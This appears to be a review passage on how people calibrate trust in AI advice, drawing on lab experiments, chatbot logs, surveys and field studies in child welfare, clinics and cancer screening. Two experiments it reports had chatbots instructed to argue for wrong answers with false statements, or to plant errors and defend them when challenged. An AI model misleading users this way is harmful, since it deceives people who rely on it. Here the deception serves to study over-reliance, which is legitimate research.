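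Seeing a model's confidence directly would help users catch only some of its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, using a more elaborate confidence measure. It also describes a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of its correct answers.

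### Learning from a chatbot's record

Even if the prose reveals so little, users might learn from experience which chatbots to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

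In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

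The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second did not. Both experiments ended with a question the participant felt unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned students to feedback or no feedback. It ended with a question they had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer.

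| Share who switched to the assistant's answer in the last conversation | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong. The assistant's record had no detectable effect on reliance without feedback, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

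The 67% who gave up a correct answer did not necessarily trust the assistant too much. Across the experiments, people who were at least 90% confident were wrong 45% of the time, so they had good reason to trust an assistant with a perfect record over four questions more than their own judgement. Switching led them to a wrong answer because the experimenters had changed how the assistant behaved. Switching by the 61% in the top row is much harder to justify. When there are only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, so people should have taken its disagreement as a sign that their own answer was correct. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure people were.

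People could sometimes recognise a false argument. In the early conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback who disagreed with the assistant adopted its view 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But those who resisted false arguments did not become more wary of the assistant afterwards. Similarly, participants in the second experiment noticed some difference in quality, rating the always-right assistant as incorrect less often than the others, but they followed all three about equally.

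Whether the truth of an argument made it more persuasive depended in large part on people's initial confidence. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's record and the truth of its argument were independent. Arguments for true and false answers were about equally persuasive to people who were 50% confident in their own answer, but true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident. People seem to need some knowledge of a subject before they can spot a bad argument about it, and those who consult a chatbot often do so because they lack that knowledge.

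Some students in the third experiment got only a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer. With feedback, 25% switched to the hinted answer when the assistant had always been right, and 6% did when it had always been wrong. Conversation was more persuasive than a hint, but it didn't clearly make people better at learning which assistants to trust.

Even people who learned that an assistant was unreliable couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, they thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong assistant was making honest errors and that someone had told it to mislead them. The reason affects whether they should trust it on other topics, since an honest mistake about physics is weak evidence about a chatbot's advice on cooking.

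These results concern human behaviour, so they depend on the task but not on how often GPT-4.5 is wrong without being told to be. The researchers picked questions that people found hard, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than a coin toss. Participants earned no money for correct answers. An assistant instructed to defend a wrong answer may also be more persuasive than one that has made a mistake and would admit it when challenged. Feedback outside the experiment is seldom as clear as a message giving the correct answer a few seconds later.

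### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and gave each decision-maker either another participant or GPT-5 as an adviser. Every decision-maker received feedback, and the adviser had been right either always or half the time. Nobody told the decision-makers whether their adviser was a person, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI.

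Across all the conversations, people ended up with an AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 65% of the time. In the first conversation, before the advisers had a record, 83% of people who disagreed with an AI ended up with its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human. In the last conversation, 90% switched to the AI's answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to show that their record mattered.

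The human advisers in the experiment were strangers with no special knowledge, so the results don't show that people trust AI more than human experts. In 48% of cases, the advisers had to argue against their own first answer. Even when arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. People may have been right to find them less convincing, and a physics teacher might have done much better.

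### Stated doubts, disclaimers and hidden answers

Several designs try to make users more careful. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, in which Kim and colleagues (2024) had a language model begin answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". The phrases affected both trust and reliance, but people were very sensitive to the wording.

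Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three designs with plain advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered two law-school admission questions and guessed the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, each time before and after seeing advice. About half of the advice was wrong by design. The designs were:

- a standing disclaimer that reminded people to verify the information
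- red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability
- advice that argued for an answer, or gave the steps towards it, without stating it

On the admission questions, the researchers calculated Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios. People who can't tell good advice from bad should have ratios that add up to about 1.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Sum |
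| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.27 |
| Highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Unstated answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.21 |

Highlighting mostly made people follow less advice, both correct and incorrect. The disclaimer was the only design that significantly improved Bo and colleagues' combined measure of appropriate reliance (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence because they tested three designs on two tasks. None of the designs made people's final answers more accurate. Because the disclaimer was identical on every answer, it could help only by prompting people to check. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring it with longer use.

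No design improved appropriate reliance in the jar task. When the advice left out the final calculation, people had to do it themselves to learn the model's number, and many apparently didn't bother. If any movement towards that number counts as reliance, they ignored harmful advice 43% of the time instead of 15%, but followed helpful advice only 67% of the time instead of 91%.

As with cognitive forcing, whether this extra caution is worthwhile depends on the model's error rate. If the model and the person disagree 100 times and each is right in 50, the ratios for highlighting imply nine more correct decisions where the model is wrong and seven fewer where it is right. If the model is right in 90 and the person in the other 10, they imply about two more and about 13 fewer.

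On the admission questions, people's confidence in their answers rose more when they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they had made the right choice. A user who judged the advice by how sure she felt afterwards would therefore misjudge how good it was.

Another problem with highlighting is that a highlighted word does not always mark a doubtful claim. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token can have a low probability because many other words would have done as well. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more, the opposite of what happened with the admission questions. Showing the uncertainty of the relations in an answer made people click fewer links and search the web less, but did not make them agree more. People may have treated the display as a substitute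 for checking, although designers usually hope it will encourage checking.

### Sources, inconsistencies and confidence labels

A source gives users something to check outside the chatbot. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues first had people think aloud while they used a language model, to find out which features of its answers affected their reliance. They then varied those features in a controlled experiment and concluded that accurate, relevant sources and visible inconsistencies were promising ways to help people rely on the right answers.

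According to Warren and colleagues' summary, sources made people more confident in their own answers and seemed to make the model more credible. People who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on the model, though they still accepted some wrong answers. People who open sources may be more careful in general, which could explain part of the difference. In other experiments, people often didn't open the sources.

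An inconsistency, such as an explanation that contradicts itself, is more like the broken line in the maze experiments, because a reader can see that something is wrong without knowing the subject. A wrong but consistent explanation gives no such warning, and such explanations may make up a larger share of the errors that a more capable model still makes.

Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels and sources on a much larger scale. In June 2025, 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's correct or incorrect answer about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble, source icons, source icons plus cautious or confident wording, or none of these. Because the researchers prepared the screenshots, the results reflect how people read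 an answer, not any particular model's error rate.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. Those who saw some indication of confidence rated answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. The confidence label therefore affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did, and both effects were small. One wrong answer gave a starting dose for a blood-pressure drug that was five times the correct dose. People were warier of medical answers, including the correct ones.

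Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points if it was and fell by 1.42 points if it wasn't, and the type of indicator no longer made a difference. This isn't surprising, because someone who knows an answer is wrong no longer needs a label that estimates its accuracy. The experiment can't show whether reliable labels would calibrate trust. High and low confidence labels appeared on both right and wrong answers, and each participant saw only one answer, so nobody could learn how well the labels predicted accuracy.

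Interviews with eight AI users suggest that the effects were also weak because people interpret confidence labels differently. A label that is accurate under one interpretation would mislead people who hold another. Some interviewees took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right. Others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

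### Signs of over-reliance in how people work

Most chatbot tasks don't end in a single answer that researchers can mark as accepted or rejected. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of over-reliance in clicks, scrolling and typing. Their 77 participants used GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to include errors, such as false admission prices, and to stand by them if challenged. For the summary and the trip plan, they measured over-reliance by how many of these errors remained in the finished work.

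A program grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers identified five patterns:

- In trip planning, people who kept more errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who kept fewer did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- People who over-relied less often read the task carefully before they turned to the chatbot.
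- In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer once and then ranked the items themselves, while others went back to it for each item.
- When summarising, they edited particular passages, while others scrolled around and pasted long blocks of text.
- Some people who over-relied hesitated before they asked the chatbot about an item, but then accepted what it told them.

Some of these patterns come from very few people; the hesitation pattern comes from nine. They are also correlations, so making people read the task first might not change how they use the answer.

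Liu and colleagues hope that software could use such signs to intervene only when someone is over-relying. But they tested people only with a chatbot with planted errors, so heavy copying was almost certain to count as over-reliance. With an accurate chatbot, the same copying would be efficient. The software would also need to estimate whether the answer was wrong, as Okamura and Yamada's drone program did before it showed a cue.

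### Experienced players who choose their AI

People seem to calibrate their trust much better when they know the subject, care about the result and see how each AI performs. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced trivia players, in nine teams, over 24 matches. Before each round, every team picked two of 16 AI agents, identified only by nicknames. Outside developers had built the agents on models including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Command-R.

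In one part of the game, an AI could buzz in with an answer before its human teammates saw it. A wrong answer could lose points and shut out the whole team, but the players could mute the AI for the rest of the game. The teams handled this delegation fairly well. Eight of the nine earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout, and those eight got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But in 73% of cases, a team muted an AI after the best moment, by which time it might already have lost them points.

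In the other part, the team agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then made its final choice.

| | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two AIs on each question | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time and missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct one. Both rates are far lower than in most experiments with online workers, and both would change with more accurate models. The teams did better than they would have by always picking the better of their two AIs, which looks like clear complementary performance. However, the best agents were right on about 80% of the questions, so a team that could have copied one of those might have done nearly as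 well. The question writers had also deliberately looked for questions on which people and AI would make up for each other's weaknesses.

When one AI agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5% of the time. Teams that chose an answer based on the agents' confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. The agents came from different developers, so a confidence score of 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. Teams also preferred explanations that contained quotations, although signs that the agent had understood the question were a better guide to whether it was right.

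When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. The themes of the rounds also changed, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. But the improvement fits Jones and colleagues' finding about feedback, because players could see which AIs had been right before choosing their next ones.

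## Observation of systems in everyday and professional use

Experiments on trust calibration mostly involve novices, short sessions and small rewards. Outside the laboratory, people may use a system for years, and if they trust it wrongly, a child may stay in danger or a cancer may go unnoticed. But researchers who observe real use seldom have a comparison group and often can't tell which advice was right. Even experts may disagree about that. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians who had identical information about a simulated patient prescribed very different doses before they saw the AI's suggestion.

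### What chatbot users type next

Chatbot logs record what people do when no experimenter has given them a task. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The answers came from 98,007 conversations in ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to take part.

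A language model labelled a user's message "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, "challenging" if the user disputed the answer, and "accepting" if the user carried on. It set aside about a quarter of the messages, such as unrelated replies. In the rest, users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but the review didn't measure how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

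Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the answers were correct, so this rate doesn't show whether users were well calibrated. Questioning 29% of answers would be too much if a chatbot were nearly always right, and too little if it were wrong half the time.

The logs also don't record what users believed. Someone who carried on may have looked the answer up elsewhere, and someone who asked "Are you sure?" may have accepted whatever the chatbot wrote next. The analysis leaves out answers that got no reply, but users might have left at that point either because they believed the chatbot completely or because they had given up on it.

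Uncertain language in an answer made little difference to what users did next. The ratio of checking to accepting was about 10% higher when an answer contained such language, after adjusting for topic, length and model. But in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, phrases such as "I am not sure" clearly lowered readers' confidence. Real users may have learned to skip these phrases because they are so common. In the ShareChat data, 62% of answers from the chatbot Grok contained them or similar language. Users may also have doubted an answer without saying so.

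Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five classifiable replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. A user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of that gap came from differences between conversations. Within a conversation, most estimates of the effect were within four points of zero. Questioning an answer therefore seems to do little to make a user warier of the next, much as students in Jones and colleagues' experiments who resisted false arguments didn't become warier of the assistant. But some chatbots may have improved their answers after a challenge, leaving users less to question.

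### Asking users about their own trust

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users, and found no sign that those who trust a chatbot more check it less. About 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). This is evidence against a strong link but not a weak one. The survey measured each attitude with a single question, which makes weak links harder to detect.

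Pyae concludes that people can trust a system and still routinely check its output. Trust is also only one influence on checking, which, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, also depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much effort it takes to find. In Pyae's survey, 68% said they always verify factual content, compared with 37% for creative ideas. A trusting user who asks about medicines may check more than a sceptical one who asks for poems, and such differences could hide an effect of trust. Researchers could test for this effect by following the same people through similar tasks as their trust changes.

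In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) asked 342 AI users in South Korea to each choose an AI system they had used and rate their own calibration, meaning whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could tell when to trust it. People who trusted their system more also rated their calibration more highly (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), and people with higher calibration ratings reported relying on the system more (0.60).

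Rehman warns that these ratings measure perceived calibration, and that people who trust a system may feel confident in their trust even when it is excessive. Someone who thinks a system is right 95% of the time will say that her high trust matches its performance, whether the true figure is 95% or 60%. If she thought her trust was too high, she would presumably lower it, so most people should feel well calibrated most of the time. Nobody can check these participants' ratings, because the survey didn't record which systems they had in mind.

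People's confidence can also mislead them about individual decisions, as it did in Bo and colleagues' experiment with admission questions.

### Caseworkers and faulty risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study real decisions for which they knew the advice had been faulty. In August 2016, the county's child-welfare hotline began using a program that showed staff a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to children in each reported family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the program labelled an investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. But the program calculated some of its inputs wrongly, often by recording zeros, so some families got the wrong score.

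In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

Staff compensated better for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After visiting these families, investigators opened cases for more than half of those whose scores should have been higher and for 15% of the others. This suggests that staff had good reasons for overriding the low scores.

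The staff did pay attention to the tool. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated scores, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool's introduction to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

Staff may never have noticed that any scores were faulty. They could still read the correct records and hear the caller's allegations, so they would have produced the same pattern if they gave some weight to the score and more to the file. A score counted as faulty if it differed from the model's intended output, which could itself be wrong about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that following the score and trusting it are different in this job. A worker may believe the risk estimate and still decide that something the caller said matters more.

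De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that learning to make these decisions before the tool existed helped staff catch its errors. If so, people hired later might catch fewer. In a later analysis of the same tool, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues found that workers' decisions were less racially disparate than the tool's would have been on its own.

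Unlike most field studies, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, had a randomised control group and an outcome that didn't depend on the social workers' judgement. They randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county to two groups. When teams of social workers met to decide whether to investigate, they had a similar risk score available for only one group. The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which they had it.

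Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also did better on a broader index of harm, though that difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Yet the teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. A researcher who counted only how often teams followed high scores might have concluded that the tool made no difference.

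Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The teams also heard the current allegation in full, which gave them important information that the model didn't use. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' income task had no such advantage. But the trial tested access to a score, and nobody measured how much the workers trusted it.

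### Clinicians and ignored alerts

Few medical studies report what clinicians do with an AI's advice. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found four that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. A high rate could mean that clinicians under-rely on a good system or that they sensibly ignore a bad one.

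*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. A tool based on GPT-4o read clinicians' notes during each visit and produced a green, yellow or red signal. Penda randomly chose about half of its clinicians to see the signals. These clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could leave their decision unchanged. For the others, the tool ran silently, so the researchers knew which alerts they would have seen and could tell how much the alerts changed behaviour.

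At first, both groups ended about 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts had barely changed what clinicians did. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the other. Penda had also made the tool faster, so coaching may not explain the whole change.

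Clinicians had several reasons besides distrust for leaving an alert unresolved. Some hadn't read it. Others wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine, so the alert came too late to be useful. Penda limited red alerts to serious problems because it worried that clinicians would start ignoring them if there were too many.

Independent physicians then judged a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the signals:

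| Final signal for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The signals were informative, but the physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, so some clinicians may have been right to ignore an alert. These figures are rough because the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Penda coached clinicians to act on alerts more often, which could have increased reliance on wrong alerts as well as correct ones.

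On balance, the tool seems to have helped. After the coaching began, clinicians who saw the signals made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a later randomised trial of the tool, followed 9,691 patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool improved clinicians' decisions but didn't significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. According to the medical news site ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

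Other hospitals and clinics have had similar trouble with alerts. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, describes a system that found many more potentially missing diagnoses than standard practice. Clinicians accepted few of its alerts, and later measures of quality didn't improve significantly.

### A test driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the operator had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip and had looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified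 her as a pedestrian.

The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly. As in the Royal Majesty case, the investigators inferred complacency largely from behaviour. The operator may have trusted the car too much, but she may also have been bored by a job that rarely required her to act. A long run of uneventful trips could have encouraged both.

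Crash investigations can't show how common over-trust is, and they rarely reveal under-trust. Researchers can observe both by following ordinary drivers, but these studies are often small, like Beggiato and colleagues' study of adaptive cruise control.

### Deciding first, in real screening

Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies of trust calibration up to 2022. Since then, a study of German breast-cancer screening has come close to a field test of a calibration design. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied the screening of 461,818 women by 119 radiologists, who chose for each examination whether to use AI-supported software. If a radiologist using the software judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software marked the suspicious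 area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. This resembles the version of cognitive forcing in which people decide before seeing the advice.

Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), and doctors then found cancer in 204 of the women with accepted alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. They would point to about 219 cancers if they were correct as often as the accepted ones, and to none if the radiologists rejected only false alarms. Eisemann and colleagues expect to learn more from two to three years of follow-up, but radiologists can't easily use such late feedback to adjust their trust.

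Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The researchers corrected these figures statistically because some radiologists preferred to use the AI software for scans it had already labelled normal. The comparison can't show whether it helped for radiologists to decide before seeing an alert, because everyone who used the software got alerts in the same way.

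The software also labelled more than half of the examinations as normal before the radiologists read them, which could encourage over-reliance. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with no label or alert. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may exploit people's tendency to follow automation. Still, radiologists who used the software found 20 cancers among the examinations labelled normal.

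Clinicians accepted more advice in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a laboratory study in which they adopted 79% of the AI diagnoses that conflicted with their own. In those cases, 96% of their final diagnoses were correct. The radiologists had more reason to be selective, because only 19% of the alerts they accepted led to a cancer diagnosis, so the difference doesn't show that they trusted their system too little.

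Field and laboratory results agree most on the value of having information independent of the system. Caseworkers who could read a family's file compensated for some faulty scores. Similarly, McGuirl and Sarter's pilots used an aid well while they could feel how the aircraft responded.

Experiments and field observations differ more on which error is common. The warnings from experiments are mostly about over-reliance, but Penda's clinicians at first left many red alerts unresolved, even though Penda's own reviewers judged the alerts generally good. Unlike clinicians with patients waiting, participants in an experiment have little to do except consider the advice.

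None of these field studies randomly assigned people to use the same system with or without a design meant to calibrate their trust, and then compared that trust with the system's known reliability. Penda randomised access to its signals but did not randomise the coaching, and Grimon and Mills randomised access to a score. A screening programme could come closer by randomly varying whether radiologists see the AI's alerts before or after their own reading, then using biopsies and later screenings to check which alerts were right.
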